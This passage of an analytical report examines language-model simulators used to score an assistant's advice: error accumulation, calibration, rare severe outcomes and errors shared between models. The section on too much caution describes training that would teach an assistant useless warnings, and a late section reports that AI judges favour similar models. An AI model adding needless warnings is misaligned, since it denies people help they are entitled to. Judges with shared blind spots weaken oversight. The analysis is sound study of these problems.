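Fine-tuning on real behaviour seems more promising in principle, but the results so far are mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play users or to behave more like people. The models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, all below the best general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to weak role-playing on complicated tasks. Small size can't fully explain them, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, scored 69.5. None of the four was trained on data from people doing these tasks, and Zhou and colleagues kept their own human conversations out of training to keep the test fair.

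Training on closely matching data can work much better, as it did in Gui and Toubia's grocery experiments. But their training data came from real shoppers answering the same kind of question the model was later tested on. For a new kind of advice, someone would first have to record what people do with it, and simulation is supposed to avoid that slow and expensive step.

Chen suggests training on conversations with customers who lost interest, or adding a separate model of willingness that controls how cooperative the simulated person is. Chen did not build either. For the person in debt, a willingness model could supply the 20% and 80% from records of how many people keep to budgets and payment plans, and the language model would only fill in the details. The willingness model would also need data on how the wording of an answer changes what people do, because an assistant in training keeps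 producing new wordings.

### What simulated people are good for

One reason to use simulated people is that they can supply more reactions than real people can. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people to test a single agent on 165 tasks, while Liang and colleagues' simulated customers supplied thousands of comparisons within days. A training method that needs so many reactions cannot get them all from people. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons.

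Simulated people can also reveal a problem even if they don't behave like an average person. The simulated patients in *MedPI* (2026), a test of medical assistants, became confused by unexplained jargon and resisted intrusive questions from a doctor who hadn't built trust. If an assistant handles such a patient badly, the fault is worth fixing even if such patients are rare. *MedPI* recommends its simulations for finding weaknesses, but explicitly not for approving a model for clinical use.

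Defenders can also point out that choosing between two options is easier than predicting exact behaviour. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on simulated shoppers, cites earlier work in which simulated users reliably detected improvements between versions of a web page, a task close to what training requires.

Chen's figures for pitches and questions show why simulators that succeed on web pages may not succeed on advice. When only one of two options puts pressure on people, the simulator's errors on the two can differ by more than the options really do. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. For advice, those people would need to bring their own problems and be free to ignore the answer.

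## How errors grow over many simulated steps

Chen's simulated parents wrote one message at a time, each following a real conversation. A simulator that predicts how a career change turns out must instead build on its own predictions, using its prediction for the first month to predict the second, and so on for years. A course of events generated this way is called a rollout. An error in one step becomes part of the input to every later step.

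If each step is correct with probability p and the steps fail independently, a rollout of n steps contains no errors with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps, that probability is about 60% when each step is 99% accurate and about 8% when each step is 95% accurate.

### Errors that fade and errors that spread

These figures can make a simulator look worse than it is, because a rollout that contains an error may still end correctly. If a simulated bonus arrives in March instead of April, the person's bank balance is wrong for a month and then right again. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of learned models of simple physical systems, found that prediction errors shrank over time for a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest. Other errors, such as the wrong colour for an office carpet, have no effect on the outcome.

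Suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error into a correct state, and each later step has a 20% chance of removing it. The share of simulations in a wrong state levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%, although 92% have had at least one error by step 50.

The same arithmetic can also make a simulator look better than it is. At 99% accuracy per step, a 50-step rollout contains half an error on average. But if every error spoils all the steps after it, about 11 of the 50 steps are wrong on average, and 40% of rollouts end in the wrong state. For example, a simulated person who resigns when the real one would have stayed has a different income and different problems from then on. Accuracy may also fall after a mistake, because the simulator then continues from a situation unlike those in its training data. In *SmallWorlds*, one model's errors were fairly low over short periods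 but grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer.

### The simulation lemma

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much damage such errors can do. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all situations and actions, between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. If the reward per step lies between 0 and r_max, and γ is the discount factor, then for any fixed policy:

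|true value − simulated value| ≤ γ × ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a proof, based on total variation distance, that the error in total value can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead count. A longer horizon has more steps in which errors can occur and more later steps for each error to affect.

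With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.9 for an effective horizon of 10 steps and 24.5 for one of 50. The largest possible total also rises from 10 to 50, so the limit grows from 9% to 49% of it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards do less harm. An error in scoring one month affects only that month, while a wrong prediction of what happened in it can affect all the months that follow.

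The lemma's limit can be too pessimistic even for the worst case. With ε = 0.05 and a horizon of 50, the formula gives 122.5, although the total can't exceed 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a stricter limit that grows less than proportionally with ε. A stricter limit is possible because a rollout that has already diverged from the real course of events can't diverge again. The probability that the two have diverged after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding up these probabilities, with later steps counting for less, gives 35.5 instead of 122.5.

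This calculation supplies the term for wrong steps that is missing from Liang and colleagues' bound on unseen consequences. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated difference in value between two answers could be wrong by at most:

| Simulated steps | From consequences not simulated | From errors in the simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
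| 20 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The total is smallest at about 13 steps. After that, each step could add more error than it removes. Typical errors will be smaller than these limits, and the best length depends on the numbers chosen, but longer hindsight isn't always better. According to the survey, some researchers keep rollouts below about ten steps because of the quadratic growth. Robotics researchers combine this practice with restarts from real data. The lemma also assumes a fixed policy, whereas the safe-horizon theorem, discussed later, is relevant to training against a simulator.

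### Tests that restart from the true state

Many tests of text simulators supply the true history before every prediction. They measure accuracy per step but can't show how errors accumulate. Wang and colleagues used this design in their 2024 test of GPT-4, which covered 2,954 steps from 31 text games. The best results under any of their prompts, including the two figures given earlier, were:

| What GPT-4 predicted | Something should change | Nothing should change |
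|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Changes in the surroundings | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 made most of its mistakes on properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict both kinds of change together, it sometimes left the surroundings unchanged, even where it had predicted their change correctly when asked about it alone. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 59.9% accuracy per step, accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps (0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006). But they did not run ten-step simulations, and the estimate assumes that something changes at every step and that errors never fade.

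*Qwen-AgentWorld* tests much newer models in the same way, on 2,170 predictions of what a computer system returns after an agent's action. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and scores it on qualities such as format, consistency and factual correctness. The larger of the two simulators trained for the project averaged 58.71 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25. These scores aren't percentages of correct predictions, so they can't replace p in the formula above. The best score was 68.49 for software engineering but only 37.82 for web search, where the response depends on facts outside the conversation, as a bank's or an employer's reply does.

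### Tests that let the simulation run on

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents complete whole tasks inside a simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The simulator was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on records of each environment. The last column below shows the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment.

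| Environment | Next state exactly right, from the true history | Replayed success relative to real success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Accuracy per step poorly predicted success on a whole task. If errors were independent, a simulator with 70.6% accuracy would complete only 3% of ten-step rollouts without an error, yet the replayed actions in the adventure games succeeded almost as often as real ones. One reason is that exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors. In the shop, the simulator was right more often per step, but its mistakes mattered more because it had to invent search results, and an agent can't buy a product that the real shop doesn't list. When Li and colleagues started the simulation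 from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

The ratio also depended on the agent. In the shop, it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o-mini succeeded so rarely that its figure is unreliable. Li and colleagues think weaker agents took actions unlike those in the training data, which came from GPT-4o. When they trained simulators of the science experiments on a smaller dataset, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 if the data came from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone. As an assistant learns, its answers may also become unlike the simulator's training data.

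Long tasks may differ from short ones in more than length. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, therefore had models predict the same final state from different distances. In CEO-Bench, a simulated company, they scored predictions of cash, subscribers and other figures out of 100:

| | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
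|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last known figures | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained simulator, one step at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained simulator, straight to the final state | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| Their own method | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

A simulator that worked one step at a time was more accurate over one step, but less accurate over ten, than one that did not. In a set of text adventures, its average error in the game's score rose nearly in proportion to the number of steps, from 0.22 after one step to 1.87 after 10 and 4.69 after 20. If the error at each step grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, the total error over all steps grows with the square of that number, which is the rate in the simulation lemma.

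The researchers' own method keeps a written record of the company's state. The model lists the changes for every step in a single pass, and ordinary code applies them to the record, so the model never has to continue from its own intermediate predictions. To test how errors spread, the researchers added a false outside event to the record, costing the company $5,000 a week. This lowered the score of a simulator that worked one step at a time by 8 to 14 points however far ahead it predicted, so the error persisted without growing much. Their own method lost 1.7 points on average. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect on either method. The smaller loss is not clearly a strength, because the simulator had no way to check whether the expense was real, and ignoring a real expense would have been a mistake.

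Another of their experiments is closer to choosing between answers. From the same starting point, the simulated company followed an aggressive growth plan, a cost-cutting plan or a control plan, and each model predicted the outcome of one of them. The score measured how much closer a prediction came to the outcome of its own plan than to those of the others, relative to a forecaster that didn't know the plan, which scores 0. Their method scored +0.024, and the two other trained simulators in the table scored −0.040 and −0.036. A simulator can therefore predict a company's finances fairly well and still be no help in choosing between plans.

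*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports a gentler decline. In environments such as terminals and household games, an ordinary language model used as a simulator passed 96.1% of checks on its simulated state in the first five steps and 89.4% after step 25. A model that fills in text in any order passed 96.8% and 91.7%. If every early error had been permanent and new ones had continued at the same rate, only around three quarters of the late checks would have passed, so the errors probably faded or did not spread.

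### Matching the text or matching the decision

A simulator is state-consistent if its predicted text matches the real text, and behaviour-consistent if its prediction leads an agent to the same next action. *Beyond State Consistency* shows that common measures can confuse the two. The paper removed either the product the agent needed or some irrelevant content from shop pages. A measure of word overlap gave 0.961 to the pages missing the needed product and 0.803 to the pages missing irrelevant content. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also wrongly scored the first group higher, at 0.824 against 0.466.

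The researchers then trained simulators for behaviour consistency. A separate, fixed model estimated how probable the agent's recorded next action was after the real page and after the predicted page, and the simulator earned more reward the closer the two estimates were. In the shop, Qwen3-8B had solved 29 of 200 tasks in reality. The number of these that also succeeded when the researchers replayed its simulated actions rose from 10 to 14. GPT-5's result almost didn't change. The measure improved in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, environment and simulator and stayed the same in the other 3, so the direction is fairly consistent, although some gains amount to a few tasks.

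Simulators trained only to match the text were also too easy for weak agents. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, completed 85 of 200 adventure games in simulation but none of the real games. Training the simulator for behaviour consistency reduced the 85 to 19. GPT-5 completed all 200 in both settings, so the original simulator understated the gap between the two agents but still ranked them correctly. One suggested explanation is that a simulator may leave out obstacles or write as though the task were nearly finished. In a simulation of advice, a bad plan could likewise appear to succeed if the obstacle that would defeat it in reality disappears after a few steps.

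### Simulated days in an office

Human lives don't follow fixed rules, so they have no exact record of what should have happened, as games and shops do. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for 43 hours and sorted what people did into six activities, including computer work, conversation and meals. They then used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate eight-hour days for the five people they had observed most, with each simulated activity depending on those before it.

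When the models worked from a description of the person, their days had 11 to 15 fewer changes of activity than real days, which had 26.7 on average. Descriptions hardly helped compared with giving only a name and pronouns. Choosing activities from each person's recorded frequencies matched the share of time spent on each activity far better, with a divergence of 0.010 instead of 0.19 to 0.24 (0 means identical), although the frequencies came from the same recordings used for the comparison. But these days had 32 to 38 more changes of activity than real days, and each person's days became even more alike. Real people's days differed from one another by 0.097, compared with 0.043 to 0.064 when a language model chose the activities and as little as 0.018 with the recorded frequencies.

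Errors also looked smaller when Cheng and colleagues averaged over the five people before comparing. A simulator could therefore describe an average office worker realistically and still be wrong about the person asking for advice. Because the study covered only five people in one office, its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It also compared whole days, so it doesn't show how the error grows from one activity to the next.

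### How simulated stories drift

A physical simulator keeps every variable at every step, but a language model has to write a fact again or find it in earlier text, and can lose it in the process. Experiments by Wang, Gao and colleagues provide some evidence of this. On 500 examples from a science game, GPT-5.2 scored 0.597 when it rewrote the whole state after each action and 0.625 when it wrote only the changes. A smaller model's score rose from 0.499 to 0.556 when it did the same. In other examples, a simulator returned an outdated subscriber count after a long series of cancellations, or kept a player in a room they had already left. In a simulated career, a visa condition mentioned in the first month might similarly be missing by the twelfth.

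Simulated people may also become more alike. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiawei Chen and others, which found that simulations of people's long-term digital activity tend towards an overly positive average person. Cheng and colleagues themselves found too little variety within each person's days, but they did not measure whether different people grow more similar as a simulation continues.

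A third possibility is that simulated events follow the conventions of stories. In fiction, a character who mentions chest pain in the first chapter usually has a heart attack later, and persistence tends to pay off. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, so their rollouts may be more eventful than real life or have neater endings. None of these studies tested this directly. The closest evidence is that weak agents succeeded too often in the simulated adventure games, but the disappearance of obstacles from the simulation could alone explain that.

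### Shorter chains and real observations

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to limit accumulated error, including regular corrections from observed evidence, and concludes that none of them eliminates it. The real search results in the shopping test show how effective such corrections can be. A simulator of advice can start from real facts about the person and the job market, but it can't be corrected with evidence from the following two years, because the assistant's training has to continue before that evidence exists.

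A model can take fewer steps, for example by predicting the person's situation after six months directly instead of week by week. In the simulated company, this gave better predictions ten steps ahead but worse ones up to five steps ahead, and its average advantage over all distances was only 0.8 points. Skipping steps can also leave out the events that decide the outcome, such as the month in which the savings run out. Keeping a written record and using code to carry unchanged facts forward preserves those events, and it gave the best average results in all three environments that Wang, Gao and colleagues tested. But all three were games or simulated businesses with fixed rules, and code can't correct a wrong prediction about what a person or an employer will do.

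## Overconfidence and rare severe outcomes

No fixed rules determine what a person or an employer will do, so a simulator can at best give each possibility an accurate probability. The best evidence of how accurately language models estimate probabilities comes from live forecasting tests, which use events that haven't happened yet, so the answers aren't available to any model. On public events, the leading AI systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters. But a simulator that forecasts this well could still miss a rare disaster that makes a piece of advice harmful on average.

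### Live tests against expert forecasters

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. A single developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world.

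Metaculus, the forecasting platform which runs the cup, also has a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. The table shows the average score of a team of leading bots against the professionals, where zero means both did equally well. The latest figure is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots against professionals |
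|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither difference in 2026 is statistically significant. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing new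 systems with predictions from 2024, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see each one with a recent market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The baseline models lack the tools that competition entries can use, so they understate what the best systems can do. Still, a model simulating the consequences of advice has no market price to use, because no market exists on questions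 such as whether a particular nurse will regret changing hospitals.

### How well calibrated the forecasts are

Prophet Arena, another live test, measures calibration as well as accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) grouped forecasts by stated probability and calculated the average gap between that probability and how often the events occurred. They used 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, and gave every model the same news and market prices.

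| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

These models are now old, and three of them were already within about four percentage points of perfect calibration on average. That error is small when forecasting a football match but large when forecasting an event that happens once in 200 cases. The forecast groups are also too broad to reveal errors about such rare events, since the lowest covers every forecast from 0 to 10%.

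Other tests have found more overconfidence. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to probabilities of about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, still lists occasional overconfidence among the flaws of current systems.

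The error can be far larger when a model predicts the success of its own work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a model that chose 87 unsolved mathematical problems and estimated its chance of solving each. The estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50% chance. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one problem the model solved and one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate 71% of the time.

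### What these tests leave out

Most test questions concern public events rather than one person's circumstances. In Prophet Arena, 76% were about sport. Most test questions also ask whether something will happen, not what an action would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute is now studying forecasts of causal effects in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a person's career.

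### A disaster in one case out of 200

Suppose someone asks whether to cancel an insurance policy they have never used. Cancelling saves a little money in 99.5% of cases, which is worth +1, and leads to a ruinous uninsured loss in the other 0.5%, which is worth −500. Keeping the policy is worth 0. The expected value of cancelling is then

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−500) = −1.505,

so "cancel" is bad advice. But if a perfectly accurate simulator runs the story 32 times, the chance that none of the runs contains the disaster is 0.995³², or 85%. In those batches, cancelling appears to be worth exactly +1. In the other 15%, the average is −14.7 or lower.

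An evaluator who compares these averages will therefore prefer "cancel" in 85% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the training data record only which answer won. With the usual loss function, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers converges to ln(0.85 / 0.15), about 1.7 points in favour of cancelling. With only one rollout per answer, "cancel" would win 99.5% of the time.

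Running more rollouts for each comparison helps, but slowly. Even with 1,000, the average has the wrong sign about 4% of the time. At that rate, the 11,000 comparisons Liang and colleagues collected for each assistant would have needed 22 million rollouts. The harm is easy to miss during training, but if 100,000 people followed the advice, they would suffer about 500 disasters. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) makes a similar point about the models' own rare behaviour, which developers may never observe before millions of people use the models.

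### Simulators that write typical stories

More rollouts only give a better estimate of the simulator's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the estimate converges on the wrong value:

| Simulator's probability of the disaster | Value of "cancel" |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | +0.75 |
| 0.2% | 0.00 |
| 0.5% (correct) | −1.5 |
| 2% | −9.0 |

The advice changes from bad to good when the risk falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%, so underestimating the risk by a factor of 2.5 is enough to bring the estimate down to that level.

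There are reasons to expect models to underestimate rare severe outcomes. A model that continues a story about a cancelled policy will usually write a typical outcome, and Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's predicted clicks were too concentrated on the most popular choices. Telling a story may also make the forecast less accurate. In the comparison with expert forecasters that included GPT-4.1, models predicted events less accurately when the prompt asked for a narrative than when it asked for the forecast directly. A rollout is a narrative, so a model might give a sensible probability for an event when asked for one, yet almost never include the event in a rollout.

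The choice of model can also affect how often severe events appear. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) used language models to write economic scenarios, then estimated investment losses from those scenarios using the same calculation. A Llama model's scenarios varied more than a GPT model's and led to more severe estimated losses, although differences in which scenarios were usable may explain part of the gap. The comparison doesn't show which model was more accurate.

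### How preference training narrows the range

Most language models that could serve as simulators have already been through RLHF or something like it, which may make bad outcomes rarer still in what they write. The best possible result of PPO's trade-off between the reward and the drift penalty has a known form:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model describes the uninsured loss in the correct 0.5% of its stories, but raters like grim stories less and give them one point lower reward. With β = 0.5, training divides the odds of the disaster by e², or about 7.4. The probability falls to 0.07%, and "cancel" becomes good advice according to the simulator.

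The size of this effect is unknown, because raters mostly judge answers to requests rather than accounts of people's lives, but its direction is consistent with older measurements. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice exam questions before this later training and 0.074 after it. Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied than ordinary fine-tuning on examples did.

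On the other hand, the well-calibrated models in Prophet Arena had also been through such training. Developers may have since become better at preserving calibration, or training may affect what a model writes unprompted more than the probability it gives when asked for one. If the second explanation is right, a simulator should give the probability of a disaster separately, instead of leaving users to infer it from the share of rollouts in which one occurs.

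### Scores that hardly punish a miss

Testing forecasts with the Brier score barely reveals the problem. If an event has a 0.5% chance, a forecaster who says 0.5% gets an average score of 0.004975, and one who says it can't happen gets 0.005. The difference is 0.000025, or 0.005².

Paleka and colleagues give an example with larger probabilities. A test has 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows only how often the rare events happen, but scores 0.15 on the other questions, where guessing 50% every time would score 0.25. Its overall score is about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although the first would be far more useful to someone deciding whether to cancel their insurance.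 Developers who choose a simulator by its Brier score may therefore choose one that is worse at predicting disasters.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is much harsher, since a forecaster who rules out an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. One such event can therefore decide the whole test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that keeps penalties finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper is about the chance that a model produces a particular harmful output, sometimes as low as one in a billion, but the same scores could apply to predicted consequences. The test would still need enough real cases to include some disasters. If disasters occur in 0.5% of cases, it takes about 600 cases to have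 a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Looking for disasters on purpose

The easiest remedy is to prompt the simulator to describe how the advice could go badly. Metaculus does something like this with its own bots, whose standard prompt has a model describe one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't before giving a probability. The prompt also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, which usually improves a forecast but doesn't help the model notice an exception. However, listing possible disasters doesn't establish how often they happen, and describing one in detail may make it seem likelier than it is.

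Once the simulator has a probability for the disaster, it can sample disasters more often than they occur and correct for this with weights. Suppose half of the 32 rollouts describe a cancelled policy followed by the uninsured loss. Each of these 16 gets a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, and each of the others gets 0.995 / 0.5 = 1.99. The estimate is

(16 × 0.01 × (−500) + 16 × 1.99 × 1) / 32 = −1.505,

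which is exactly right, with no more rollouts than before. But the calculation uses the 0.5% as an input. With 0.05% instead, it would give +0.75 just as precisely.

If the simulator can't give the probability directly, it can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities of more common events. Suppose 20% of households have a serious leak or fire over the period, 10% of those have damage they can't repair themselves, and 25% of those can't pay for repairs. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.5%, and each is large enough to estimate from a modest number of rollouts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* divides small probabilities into stages in this way.

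Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method that needs no extra training. They pause partly written texts, take more samples from those that seem likelier to end in the rare event, and use weights to correct the estimate for this uneven sampling. This was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks. They choose which texts to sample more by reading the model's internal activations, which a developer can't do with a closed model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers prompts that have passed a brief first check but may still produce failures, and saves effort by running extra rollouts only where they are likely to matter.

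All these methods estimate how often the model writes about a disaster, and only real records can show how often the disaster happens. Insurers know how many households make large claims, and courts record bankruptcies. AI forecasters are good at looking up such frequencies. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says their main advantage over people is that they can base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates. For advice, it is hard to find a record of similar people who took the same step, and such a record may be confounded.

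Records can also be used to correct all of a simulator's probabilities, but this may make the small ones less accurate. A common correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant and can add a second constant. A multiplier of 0.7 reduces an overconfident 90% to 82%, which may be the right correction. It also raises 0.5% to 2.4%, almost five times the true risk in the insurance example. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns that using one correction for all questions can distort extreme predictions that were already well calibrated, and it adjusts the correction for each source of questions.

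### Scoring by the worst outcomes

An evaluator could also judge advice by its bad outcomes instead of its average. One option is a low quantile, such as the result that only 5% of cases fall below. That would miss the insurance disaster, because the 5% quantile of cancelling is still +1. The average of the worst 5% of cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, does include it:

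0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 1 = −49.1.

This ranks the answers correctly, but only if the rollouts contain the disaster at all, and 85% of batches of 32 do not.

Such scores also rule out risks worth taking. If cancelling saved ten times as much, its expected value would be 0.995 × 10 − 2.5 = 7.45, yet the average of the worst 5% would still be −41. The −500 was already meant to reflect how bad the loss would be for this person, so giving it extra weight arguably counts the same harm twice. The extra weight makes more sense as a margin of safety when the simulator probably underestimates how often the disaster happens.

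### Too much caution

A simulator can also make the opposite error and predict disasters everywhere. If it gives every action a 2% chance of a −500 outcome, even a harmless step worth +1 scores about −9. Advice to do nothing, or to consult a professional, scores 0 and so ranks higher. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give useless warnings.

Looking harder for rare events tends to produce false alarms. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) used a language model's reading of online discussion to warn of extreme events in share prices. For Nokia, warnings preceded 52% of the events, but only 8.8% of warnings were followed by one. Random warnings would have been right about 6.3% of the time. For another share, warnings preceded only 24% of events.

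The simulator can reduce this bias by treating caution as an action with its own consequences. If someone asks whether to start taking a prescribed blood pressure drug, the simulator should search as thoroughly for what could go wrong without the drug, including a stroke, as for what could go wrong with it. It also should not give "Ask your doctor" a score of 0 by default, because the person may wait three months for an appointment or never make one.

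## Errors shared by the assistant and the simulator

Even an accurate simulator can correct the assistant only where their errors differ. Suppose the assistant has wrongly learned that early pension withdrawals are tax-free, and so recommends one to a user who asks about it as a way to deal with credit card debt. A simulator that has learned the correct rule will describe a large tax bill, and the evaluator will mark the answer down. But if the simulator has learned the same false rule, it will describe someone who clears their debts and has money left over, and training will reward the mistake.

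### How many mistakes a second model catches

Suppose the assistant and the simulator are each wrong on 10% of claims, all of which are simply true or false. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same claims. When the assistant is wrong, the probability that the simulator is wrong too is

0.1 + ρ × 0.9.

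With independent errors, the simulator confirms 10% of the assistant's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.6, it confirms 64%. For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the simulator confirms | 10 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Correct claims the simulator disputes | 90 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Share of confirmed claims that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

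A developer who doesn't know the right answers could easily prefer the second simulator, because it agrees with the assistant on 92.8% of claims, compared with 82% for the first.

The 64% figure applies when both models make the same mistake. If a question has three equally likely wrong answers, a simulator whose errors are independent of the assistant's would confirm only 3.3% of the assistant's mistakes.

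### Measured agreement in error

Language models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. With a 60% match, the simulator in the example would confirm about 38% of the assistant's mistakes on questions with three wrong answers.

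Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other shared features. The researchers also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overrated weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct, and underrated stronger ones, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake. Training an assistant with a weaker simulator could therefore teach it to stop giving correct advice where the simulator is wrong.

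Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

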